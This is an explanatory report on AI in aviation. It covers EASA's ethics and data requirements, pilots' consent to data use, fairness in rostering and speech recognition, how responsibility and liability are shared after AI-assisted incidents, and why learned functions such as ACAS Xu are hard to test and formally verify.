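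Detecting a pilot's collapse also takes far less data than measuring workload. An eye-tracking camera, or a prompt the pilot must answer every few minutes, might be enough. Brain-activity sensors would need a separate justification, and the need to detect incapacitation doesn't justify storing the readings afterwards or using them to rank pilots.

An airline that removes the second pilot to save money creates the risk that the monitoring then reduces. The comparison should therefore include a two-pilot crew without sensors as well as a lone pilot without them.

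### Collective consent and payment for pilots' data

Airlines already monitor pilots through Flight Data Monitoring programmes, which collect data from their flights to look for safety problems. According to ECA and IFALPA, pilots consent to this on the condition that the airline uses the data only for safety monitoring and investigation, keeps it confidential, protects it against criminal, administrative or commercial misuse, and does not move it out of the programme without further consent.

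Training an AI function on those recordings is a new use, and the associations want a new agreement for it. They ask for regulatory safeguards, periodic oversight and "collective specific consent", meaning the professionals agree as a group to a particular use. Where the data has continuing commercial value, they want a legal agreement that compensates the professionals collectively.

Collective consent is a sensible answer to the employer's power, since an association can refuse without risking anyone's job. The GDPR also lets EU countries set more specific rules for employment through collective agreements. But a majority can agree to something that a minority finds intolerable, which matters more when the data records brain activity than when it records flap settings. A collective agreement should therefore set minimum protection and leave individuals their own rights beyond it.

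Developers can reply, with good reason, that safety models need the data. ECA and IFALPA themselves accept that most AI systems require or benefit from large data sets, and that AI could find patterns in flight data that people would struggle to detect. EASA requires training data to be complete and representative. If many pilots withheld their data, the model would learn only from the others. A workload monitor trained mostly on young volunteers might misread older pilots, so it could work less well for the pilots who kept their data private.

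This is a reason to share data for safety purposes on fair terms, but it does not follow that a manufacturer may use the data for any product or that it owes the pilots nothing.

The demand for payment is harder to assess. The data would not exist without the pilots, and a product built on it may earn money for years. But the airline has already paid them for the flights, and controllers and engineers contribute to the same records. Payment could also weaken consent, because a pilot who is short of money may agree to sensors that a better-off colleague would refuse. Paying into a group fund instead of paying pilots individually reduces that pressure.

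The position paper is not entirely consistent. ECA and IFALPA want a share of the commercial benefit, but elsewhere they want to bar manufacturers from aggregating pilots' data for commercial purposes and to keep its use within the originally certified system. Read strictly, the second demand would stop even a paying manufacturer from using data from one aircraft to build a safer monitor for the next. A workable agreement would have to distinguish safety improvements from commercial ones.

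Issue 02 offers little guidance on this because EASA left the ownership and use of training data and data from end users' interactions with the system to Issue 03.

### Rostering by family and social life

A roster affects people's lives more directly than most AI functions do. The family and social data in Berlenga's rostering case might make rosters kinder, but it can also make them unfair even when the software works correctly. Suppose an airline has 40 crew members, half of them with young children, and 20 duties to fill on Christmas Day. Parents rate the day off at 2 points and the others rate it at 1. If the airline splits the duties evenly, ten parents and ten others get the day off, and total satisfaction is 30 points. A system that maximises satisfaction gives every parent the day off and reaches 40. It will do the same each year, so crew without children will work every Christmas.

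Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. An even split treats everyone the same, priority for parents responds to need, and a rotation evens things out over several years but disappoints some parents every year. No algorithm can choose between these, so the airline has to choose with its crews and then instruct the system accordingly.

Leaving family status out of the data would not remove the problem, because a pattern of requests for school holidays reveals who has children. Regular requests for a particular day of the week may also reveal a person's religion. A model that learns from old rosters can pick up the planners' past favouritism. And if people who volunteer more information get better rosters, those who keep their lives private are at a disadvantage, so sharing information becomes less voluntary.

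There is, however, a safety argument for using some personal information. A pilot with a newborn baby probably sleeps badly, and a system that took this into account might predict fatigue better than one that only counted hours. That would justify asking about sleep or fitness for duty, which is much narrower than asking about social habits. For ordinary preferences, crew members can bid for the days they want without telling the planner why.

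An applicant could probably get the Christmas roster through the ethics-based assessment in Issue 02. EASA encourages a check for effects on fairness, but it directs applicants to the detailed questions only when the effect has "safety relevance". ET-04 has the same limit, and a legal roster that crews resent but that gives them enough rest does not obviously have safety relevance. The broader bias duty in the 2025 proposal could cover the roster, but only if aviation rules apply to the rostering tool, and the narrower definition of "safety component" suggests that many such tools will fall outside those rules. In that case, data protection authorities, labour authorities and courts applying equality law are better placed to act than EASA, but they will generally act after a complaint, when the roster is already in use.

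### Accents on the radio

EASA's approach works better for the survey's radio monitor, which interrupts some voices more than others, because a speech recogniser that fails on certain accents is unsafe as well as unfair.

EASA deals with accents in its data quality requirements, not in its ethical objectives. According to a note in Issue 02, representative data sets should reflect the diversity of end users where relevant, for example in their accents. The applicant therefore has to collect enough accented speech, which is a more concrete task than raising developers' awareness of bias. The note does not limit how much worse the recogniser may perform for one accent than for another.

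Engineers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If a pilot says "climb flight level one two zero" and the system produces "climb flight level one zero zero", it has made one error in six words, or 17%. A misheard greeting counts as much as a misheard altitude, so a tolerable word error rate can hide dangerous mistakes. An applicant should also report separate error rates for call signs, altitudes and headings.

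An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose that 90% of calls come from speakers for whom the error rate is 4%, and the other 10% from speakers for whom it is 20%. The overall rate is 5.6%, which looks respectable. Real rates vary with the radio, background noise and speed of speech as well as accent, so a fair comparison between accents has to use similar conditions.

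Adjusting the monitor's sensitivity does not fix this. If it interrupts at the slightest doubt, pilots with unfamiliar accents will face constant interruptions on a busy frequency, but if it stays silent whenever recognition is uncertain, they lose protection against real misunderstandings. Only better recognition of their speech gives them the same service as everyone else, and that requires recordings of their voices. These recordings are personal data, so the developer needs the consent and safeguards that the pilots' associations are asking for.

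The consequences may continue after the flight. If the airline keeps a log of interruptions, a pilot with an unfamiliar accent will seem to cause more misunderstandings than colleagues do. International standards already require pilots and controllers to prove their English for radio use, and anyone who has passed should not be held responsible for a machine's speech recognition errors. ECA and IFALPA raise the same concern about training and want developers to reduce bias in AI tools that grade pilots' performance.

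The wording of ET-04 in Issue 02 would require an applicant to address a recogniser that missed wrong altitudes. It is less clear that the applicant would have to address an over-cautious monitor that only wore some pilots down, unless the applicant accepted, as it should, that distraction is a hazard.

### Ethics inside or outside the approval

Not every authority makes ethics part of approval. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) discusses the EU's ethics guidelines separately from the FAA's roadmap, which it covers under the heading of AI safety assurance.

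There are good reasons to confine an aviation authority to safety. Its staff know how to judge failure rates and test evidence, but they have no special competence in deciding how an airline should share out Christmas duties. An applicant can't plan for whatever an official may find socially unacceptable, as it can for a numerical target. Europe already has data protection authorities, labour inspectors and courts to judge such matters, and EASA could contradict them.

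The main argument for including ethics is timing. An aviation authority sees the design before anybody uses it and can withhold approval. By the time a data protection authority investigates a complaint, the aircraft may already have sensors that send raw heart signals to the airline, and replacing certified equipment is slow and expensive. The decisions that protect pilots best, such as keeping the signal in the cockpit, are cheap only at the design stage. This argument is persuasive for functions that handle personal data, and it would justify EASA itself checking the data flows of a physiological monitor instead of accepting a confirmation.

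In practice, EASA is closer to the safety-only position than its framework suggests. It requires a written assessment and proof that data protection has been considered, but in Issue 02 it addresses unfairness mainly where safety is at stake. Similarly, in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA names "ethics and societal acceptance" as one of its framework's four themes, but ethics is not among the six areas in which it suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Those areas range from intended function to operational monitoring, and fairness comes up only in a question about representative data.

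If EASA's proposal becomes law, an American manufacturer that wants European certification for an AI function that the proposal covers will also have to assess the function's ethical effects. The assessment may improve the design for everyone who flies the aircraft, but it will not bind an American airline that later uses the recordings against its pilots. The pilots' protection would depend on American privacy and employment law and on what their union has negotiated.

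## Responsibility when people and AI share a task

*Responsibility* means having a task to do, *accountability* means having to explain and answer for how it turned out, and *legal liability* means that a court can order compensation or impose a punishment. A controller can therefore be in charge of a task without deserving blame when it goes wrong, and a company can owe compensation without having been careless. When an AI function shares the task, the person closest to the outcome may have had little influence over it.

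### One wrong climb and four parties

Suppose a controller is handling ten aircraft. One is cruising at 35,000 feet, and another is climbing to 37,000 feet on a crossing track. An AI tool recommends letting the second aircraft keep climbing, because it predicts that the second will be well above the first when their paths cross. The controller accepts after a few seconds. But the second aircraft is heavy and the air is warm, so it climbs more slowly than predicted. Nobody is hurt, but it passes 600 feet above the first aircraft and three nautical miles away, in airspace where the rules require 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles horizontally.

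The tool is at EASA's Level 1B if the controller then reads the instruction to the crew, and at Level 2A if pressing "accept" sends it automatically.

| Party | Responsibility | Accountability | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Keeping the aircraft apart | Reports the incident and explains the decision | Rarely pays compensation personally, but may face prosecution in some countries |
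| Air navigation service provider | Choosing the tool, training controllers, limiting their workload | Answers to the authority for the safety of the service | Usually the main target of a claim about air traffic control |
| Manufacturer | Training the model on enough heavy aircraft and warm days, and declaring its limits | Answers to the authority and the customer for the design | Owes compensation if a defect in the tool injures somebody |
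| Authority | Checking the evidence before approval and supervising use afterwards | Answers to government, legislators and the public | Possible, but hard for a claimant to establish |

All four have something to answer for in this incident, but nobody owes compensation because nobody suffered any damage.

Each party's share of the fault depends on facts that the outcome alone does not reveal. The controller is more at fault if the display showed the slow climb and there was time to notice it, and less so if the tool showed only "conflict resolved". The provider may have known from earlier reports that the tool overestimates climbs on warm days, or the manufacturer may have trained the tool on data that included few heavy aircraft. These failings can all occur together, so finding one doesn't clear the other parties.

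### What EASA's respondents said

Berlenga asked respondents to imagine a similar incident in which they were the human planner working beside a digital controller. The digital controller failed and let two aircraft come too close, but there were no consequences. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider (the deployer) | 34.2% | 39.0% |
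| Designer of the digital controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the digital controller | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner (the end user) | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The service provider ranked first for responsibility partly because the designer and manufacturer were separate options. These are often the same company, and together they received 37.6% of the answers, more than the service provider. For accountability, the service provider still ranks first when the two are combined.

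The authority's share rises sharply from the first question to the second. This makes sense if respondents thought that an authority should answer for what it approves, even though it does not control traffic. However, the two questions differ by a single word, and respondents may have understood "accountable" in different ways.

The planner's low share is weaker evidence about the controller in the worked incident, because the digital controller in Berlenga's scenario implemented its solution by itself and the planner never accepted it. The question also stated that the system's failure had caused the incident. Even so, 29 of the 231 respondents held the planner responsible. One person who objected to the scenario wrote: "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine."

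Research on cars suggests that respondents would have blamed a controller more if the controller had accepted the solution. According to the studies reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), people assign less responsibility to the human as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. They still assign the human some responsibility at high levels of automation.

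The pilots' associations seem to take the opposite view from EASA's respondents. ECA and IFALPA write that "ultimate responsibility still lies with human operators", including controllers and maintenance staff. But the associations add the condition that end users must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority for as long as they remain accountable. The digital controller does not meet that condition, so the associations would presumably object to the system before blaming the planner.

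The two positions are therefore compatible where the AI function acts alone, since both tie responsibility to control. They may still differ where a person accepts an AI recommendation. ECA and IFALPA would leave the controller with ultimate responsibility in that case, which the survey did not cover. "Ultimate responsibility" is best read as having the final decision and having to explain it. If it also meant carrying the liability, a service provider could cite the associations to argue that their own members are liable, while ignoring the condition.

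### The argument from control

Behind both positions is an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. People should answer for an outcome only as far as they could control it.
2. Controlling an outcome takes enough information, time and authority to change it.
3. A person who supervises an AI function often lacks at least one of these.
4. That person should therefore often answer for only part of the outcome, or for none of it.

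The third step has good support. ICAO notes that automation can turn an active controller into a monitor, a job that people are "not particularly good at", and that a system which performs well encourages over-reliance. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also describes a "double bind" in which an operator has a duty but not enough authority to fulfil it.

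*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room where an operator uses an alert system. In this model, if the system is so much better than the operator that a rational operator would always follow it, the operator adds nothing and has no causal responsibility for the result.

An employer can create that situation without changing the software. Suppose the conflict tool is wrong once in 1,000 solutions, and a controller's check catches half the errors but also rejects one good solution in 50. Over 100,000 solutions, the check stops 50 errors and causes about 2,000 needless rejections. The check is probably still worthwhile, because a collision is much worse than a delay. But an employer under pressure to reduce delays might tell controllers to accept every solution, and the controllers would then only be passing on the tool's decisions.

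People may blame the operator even when the operator had limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, who takes the blame.

Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board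 died.

Elish acknowledges that the crew's responses led to the crash but objects to treating them as the whole explanation. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The controls also gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. American news coverage nevertheless focused on the crew.

Elish traces this partly to certification. An autopilot that hands over control as specified has worked correctly, and no certificate covers its interaction with the pilot. If that interaction breaks down, only the pilot appears to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and she reports that courts have consistently upheld this. In her view, responsibility has not changed even though people and machines now share control.

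On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about the same crash. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and that Air France had not trained its pilots for it. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge said "nothing can be held against" the crew.

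A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality", as reported in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal court differed mainly on causation. It saw the pilots' actions as part of a chain of events that the companies' failures had started.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the conviction may not stand. It does show that a court can hold parties other than the nearest operator responsible. But it came 17 years after the crash, and the pilots had died, so the court never had to decide whether to convict them. The conviction also does not refute Elish, who wrote about public blame, not legal liability.

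Elish also accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had attributed the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry, before the press reported the accidents. The controller in the worked incident might benefit in the same way, because investigators can usually examine a loss of separation that injured no one before the press reports it.

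### Objections to the argument

The argument works only if control includes control over the conditions, such as what data to train on, what limits to declare and how many aircraft to give one controller. If control is taken literally, the first step excuses almost everyone, because the manufacturer did not choose this particular climb prediction, the provider's managers were not at the screen, and the authority approved the system, not the individual recommendation. On the broader reading, the organisations had a good deal of control, often more than the controller did.

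A second objection is that aviation deliberately makes command responsibility strict. A captain answers for the whole flight, including a colleague's mistakes, because somebody has to decide in an emergency and a captain who expected to share the blame might hesitate. This is a good reason to give one person the final decision and require them to explain it afterwards, but it doesn't justify punishing them for a fault nobody on board could have detected. A captain can also refuse to depart with defective equipment, whereas a controller usually has to work with the tool the employer has installed.

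Another worry is that if several parties share the blame, each will take less care. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes "people create safety" as a core tenet of aviation, but a controller who expects the provider to answer for everything may stop checking.

Sharing blame need not have that effect if each party has a specific task, since one party's failure does not excuse the other's. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. *What's my role?* (2024) treats the driver as blameworthy for failing to watch the road. It also identifies a separate failure by Uber, which did not monitor the driver's attention because it underestimated how much people relax when automation works well.

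Putting all the responsibility on the end user can also give organisations less reason to fix the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that having a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users while the companies that provide the AI disclaim responsibility for the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) says that the nearest operator is often the easiest to sue, and that it is unfair to hold operators morally responsible when their role demands too much of them.

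### Just culture when following or overriding AI

EU Regulation 376/2014, which governs the reporting of safety incidents, defines *just culture* as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that match their experience and training. It does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The protection exists because people who expect punishment for honest mistakes stop reporting them.

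The definition covers decisions in general, so it should apply both to following an AI recommendation and to overriding one. The decision must have been reasonable for someone with that training and information, regardless of whether the recommendation turned out to be correct. The controller who accepted a plausible climb would be protected, as would a controller who rejected a correct recommendation because the aircraft seemed slow. A controller who accepted a recommendation knowing that it would bring two aircraft too close would not be protected.

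In practice, overriding the AI may be riskier for a controller's career than following it. If the override was a mistake, the log shows that the AI was right, whereas a controller who follows bad advice can at least point to the advice. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability may lead people to protect themselves at the expense of the best decision. A controller might accept a doubtful recommendation for that reason.

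A policy of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations could add to the imbalance. It says that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation caused by a "resolution advisory" from an automated system. That term usually refers to an instruction from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. If the policy also covered AI recommendations to controllers, it would protect controllers who follow them, but it would need to protect those who override them just as clearly.

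IFATCA (2025) has since asked what liability controllers would have if they were advised, or even compelled, to obey a machine. Compulsion is the easier case, because a controller who is not allowed to refuse has no control over the decision. The organisation that imposed the rule should answer for the decision.

Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether AI requires revising the just culture "playbook". The legal definition can probably stay as it is, but employers need to explain how they will apply it. "Training" should include practice with the tool's typical errors, because controllers can hardly be expected to recognise errors they have never seen.

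Just culture also has a legal limit. Regulation 376/2014 restricts how employers and authorities may use a report, but national criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may bring charges.

### What EU law provides

The EU has no liability law specific to AI in aviation. The European Commission proposed a general directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so other laws have to determine who is liable. Those laws would apply if, in the worked incident, one crew had to descend sharply and a passenger broke an arm.

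The passenger would normally claim from the airline first. Under the Montreal Convention, which EU law applies to European airlines, an airline must compensate a passenger injured in an accident on board even if it did nothing wrong. For damages above 151,880 special drawing rights, a little under €200,000, it can avoid paying the excess by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. The airline could then try to recover its costs from the service provider or the manufacturer. Claims against the provider depend on national law, because the EU has no common rules on liability for air traffic control.

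The passenger could also sue the manufacturer for a defective product. Lawyers have disputed whether software on its own counts as a product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. Directive 2024/2853 defines software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a conflict tool already in use stays under the old rules unless it is later modified substantially enough to count as a new product.

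Claimants under the new directive have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

A manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak in the worked incident, because engineers could have found the shortage of heavy aircraft by counting them in the training data. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an airline could not use it to recover the cost of a damaged aircraft.

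### What an investigator would need

Investigators depend on recordings to separate these contributions. After the Air France crash, searchers did not recover the flight recorders until 2011, and without them nobody could have reconstructed how the stall warning stopped and restarted. For the wrong climb, an investigator would need:

- the data the tool received, including the aircraft's actual rate of climb
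- the exact version of the model, because an updated one might give a different answer
- what the controller's screen showed and when, including any alternatives and confidence levels
- what the controller did, how long it took, and how much other traffic there was
- whether the conditions were within the tool's operational domain
- the controller's training on the tool, and earlier reports of similar errors

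ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what an operator saw at any moment "without bias from the learning model". This condition is sensible because a model's later explanation of why it recommended a climb is a new output, not a record of what happened.

Establishing responsibility also depends on how long records are kept. International standards require air traffic service providers to keep radio and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate an incident reported the same day, but too short to reveal that a tool misjudges climbs every summer. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this duty is not in the section of the Act that the Commission must take into account for aviation. EASA and the Commission would therefore have to set a suitable period themselves.

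The same log can also harm the controller by showing that the decision took only four seconds. ECA and IFALPA want professionals' data protected, which would shield the controller, but an injured passenger may need the log to prove a defect. One compromise would give courts the tool's inputs and outputs but let only safety investigators see data on the controller's behaviour. That data might also show that four seconds was all the time the controller had, so the controller should be able to release it.

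## What makes an AI function hard to check

*Complexity* means the features of an AI function that make its behaviour hard to predict, trace or test exhaustively. It has four main sources: the number of possible inputs, behaviour that comes from data rather than written requirements, interaction with other systems, and change after approval. Because of these, an authority can approve the climb tool in good faith without knowing that it will go wrong on a warm day.

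### Where complexity comes from

A learned function is hard to check because nobody can tell from the model which inputs it treats alike. The number of inputs alone does not make a function hard to check. An altitude-hold function that compares two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, but an engineer can see from the formula that it treats 30,000 feet and 30,001 feet in the same way, so a few well-chosen tests can stand for the rest.

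An AI function is hard to check because its behaviour is hard to trace to its requirements. Aircraft developers break a broad requirement into more detailed ones until each matches a piece of the system, a practice called flow-down. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA says flow-down may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

Testing an AI function one input at a time misses behaviour that arises only when its outputs affect its later inputs. If a collision-avoidance system tells an aircraft to turn, the turn changes the positions from which the system calculates its next instruction. An instruction that looks sensible by itself can therefore be part of a bad sequence.

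Evidence used to approve an AI function can become unreliable when the model or its operating conditions change. An engineer who changes one line of conventional code can usually list what depends on it, but retraining can adjust every parameter in a model at once, so the new version may behave differently on any input. Conditions can also change while the model stays the same, for example when an airline buys aircraft that climb faster. EASA's Issue 02 covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which rules out learning in service but not later updates or a changing fleet.

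### What complexity is not

People often call an AI function complex when they mean that it is opaque, new or dangerous. An *opaque* function is one whose workings people can't inspect or understand, *novelty* is a lack of experience with it, and *criticality* is how bad the consequences of failure are. Each of these can occur without the others:

- A conventional gate-planning program may apply thousands of interacting rules to 300 flights. It is complex, but staff can read every rule, airports have used such programs for decades, and a mistake causes delay and not injury.
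- A caterer's secret formula for the number of meals to load is opaque, even if it is short, old and harmless.
- A tool that went live last week and reminds office staff about expiring parking permits, using five published rules, is merely new.
- The mechanical valve that stops excess pressure from building up in a cabin is critical, but it is also simple, familiar and open to inspection.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed 70 publications and plotted AI applications by complexity and criticality. They found a cluster of computer-vision applications high on both. They suggest testing assurance methods on applications with high complexity but low criticality, where a failure of the method would do little harm. Their measure of complexity depends on the algorithm and the amount of data, so it is narrower than the four sources above and could underrate the complexity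 of a small model that interacts heavily with other systems.

The case study by Luettig and colleagues shows that complexity and criticality are separate. The system, ADIMA, identifies light-emitting diodes by measuring how their voltage varies with current. If it detects no lights, Luettig and colleagues rate the effect as negligible for cabin lighting but hazardous for emergency lighting. The emergency lighting therefore needs much stronger evidence, even though the classification method is the same in both cases.

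The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the caterer's formula would end its opacity, and a year of use would make the permit tool familiar, but neither remedy would make the gate-planning program easier to test.

### Why testing runs out

Take a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, which is too small to show a usable runway. If each of its 100 pixels can have any of 256 shades, the number of different images is

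256¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴¹

A computer that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

This number overstates the task, because nearly all of those images are random speckle that no camera pointed at an airfield would produce. Testing only realistic images, however, would require defining them precisely enough to sample them fairly, and nobody can do that for runways. The MLEAP consortium, which studied for two years how to approve machine learning for EASA, also concluded in its May 2024 report that the input space is too large to sample exhaustively.

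Testers can instead run the system for a long time and count failures. Certification guidance for large aircraft sets a target of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a flawless run so long that a worse system would manage it less than 5% of the time:

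T = ln(20) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, accumulates 3.65 million hours a year. It would need some 820 years to reach the required number of hours without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or 1,300 years. The calculation also assumes that the software and its operating conditions stay the same, so the count would have to restart after a significant update.

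Testing works much better for modest targets. The same fleet would need only 30 days to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. Simulation can add hours faster than real flight, but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces rare events, which people know least about.

Conventional software could not be tested for three billion hours either. Aviation therefore assigns no failure rate to software and instead requires more rigorous development as criticality rises, including proof that every requirement has matching code and tests. Much of that proof is lost with a learned function, so checking it has to rely more on testing, even though testing is weakest for such functions.

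### ACAS Xu, a network small enough for proofs

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The best-known aviation example, from 2017, concerns an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated the best advisory for each situation and stored the answers in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

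Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. It has 300 internal nodes in six layers and about 13,300 adjustable parameters. The network is opaque because nobody can understand it by reading those parameters, but it is not very complex.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked these networks with a method built on simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once you know which case applies at every node, the whole network is a linear formula that simplex can handle. But 300 nodes with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

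Reluplex lets nodes break the positive-or-zero rule temporarily and corrects them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only when a node needs repeated correction. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to resolve the rest.

To check a property, the researchers searched for an input that would violate it. If they found one, they had a counterexample. If the search showed that no such input existed, the property held throughout the specified region, including all the points between any test cases. They checked ten properties in this way, including these:

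| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
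| With an intruder close and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The last result exposed an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers said that retraining would correct it. They decided that the 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. A network that has just advised a turn may continue to do so even when the other aircraft is far away. The fault was in the property rather than the networks, so the usefulness of a proof depends on whether the property was well chosen.

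Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee their results because their software used rounded arithmetic. Some of the proofs were also slow, with one property of a single network taking 50 hours.

Even so, the proofs provided assurance that testing could not. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the formula above would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one encounter in 500,000 goes wrong, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

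### A correct network in an unsafe system

Each property in the table concerns a single output. The properties do not show that two aircraft will not collide, because that depends on how the aircraft turns and what the networks advise over the following seconds.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole control loop. They started from every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they calculated where the aircraft could have been and whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the next step. If they reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the encounter begins, they had found a complete path from safety to near-collision.

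To make this possible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a limited set of values and ran the networks on each combination. This is practical with five inputs. If each had 100 possible values, there would be 10 billion combinations, which is a large but manageable number for a computer. Even the tiny image has far too many combinations for this approach.

Bak and Tran made the conditions as easy as they could, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flew straight. They still found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, led to collisions. When they restricted the speed of the aircraft carrying the system, they could prove that the version with rounding was safe.

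These results apply to an early prototype and are not evidence about any version in service, but they show why the definition of complexity should include interaction. Individual advisories can satisfy important properties even when the sequence leads to a collision. Anyone who approved the system based only on the 2017 proofs would have missed this.

### How far formal verification reaches now

Formal verification, the general name for such mathematical proofs, has advanced a good deal since 2017. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The winning tool supports image-processing networks and transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers.

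Despite this, Kaulen and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem. The tools' proofs about images are usually *local*. For example, a tool may prove that a network will still recognise the runway in one photograph if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof does not cover the same runway seen from another angle, let alone a different runway.

Faster computers will not remove this limit entirely, because the larger difficulty is specifying what to prove. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, and the original table provides a correct answer to compare with the network's. For a network that recognises runways, nobody has a formula that includes all images of runways and excludes all images of motorways, and such a formula could replace the network.

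For larger networks, one competing team added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. These may be enough for a function with a modest safety target, but they again depend on whether the sample was representative.

The verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They usually did not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, they accepted a claimed violation only if the tool produced an input that caused it. An authority could sensibly adopt the same rule, but it has no equally simple way to check a claim that a property holds.

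### Learning assurance

EASA addresses the loss of traceability through *learning assurance*, which is all the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen (*generalisation*) and keep working when its inputs vary or contain disturbances (*robustness*).

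Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA stretches this into a W to fit in the learning steps:

1. Developers specify what the learned part must do and under which conditions.
2. They collect, label and prepare data, keeping training data apart from test data.
3. They train the model and check its performance and robustness.
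4. They convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft or in the control centre, and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
5. They independently verify the data and the learning, then test the complete system against the original requirements.

The conversion in step 4 is easy to overlook. A model trained on powerful computers may have to run on a small processor that uses less precise numbers, so a borderline result could change from "runway" to "no runway", or the reverse.

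EASA has become more cautious about what this process can deliver. In 2021, it said the main challenge was to provide "guarantees" that a model would generalise to unseen operational data (Aviation Today, 2021). By Issue 02, in 2024, it was asking for "an adequate level of confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, but it leaves the assessor to decide what counts as adequate.

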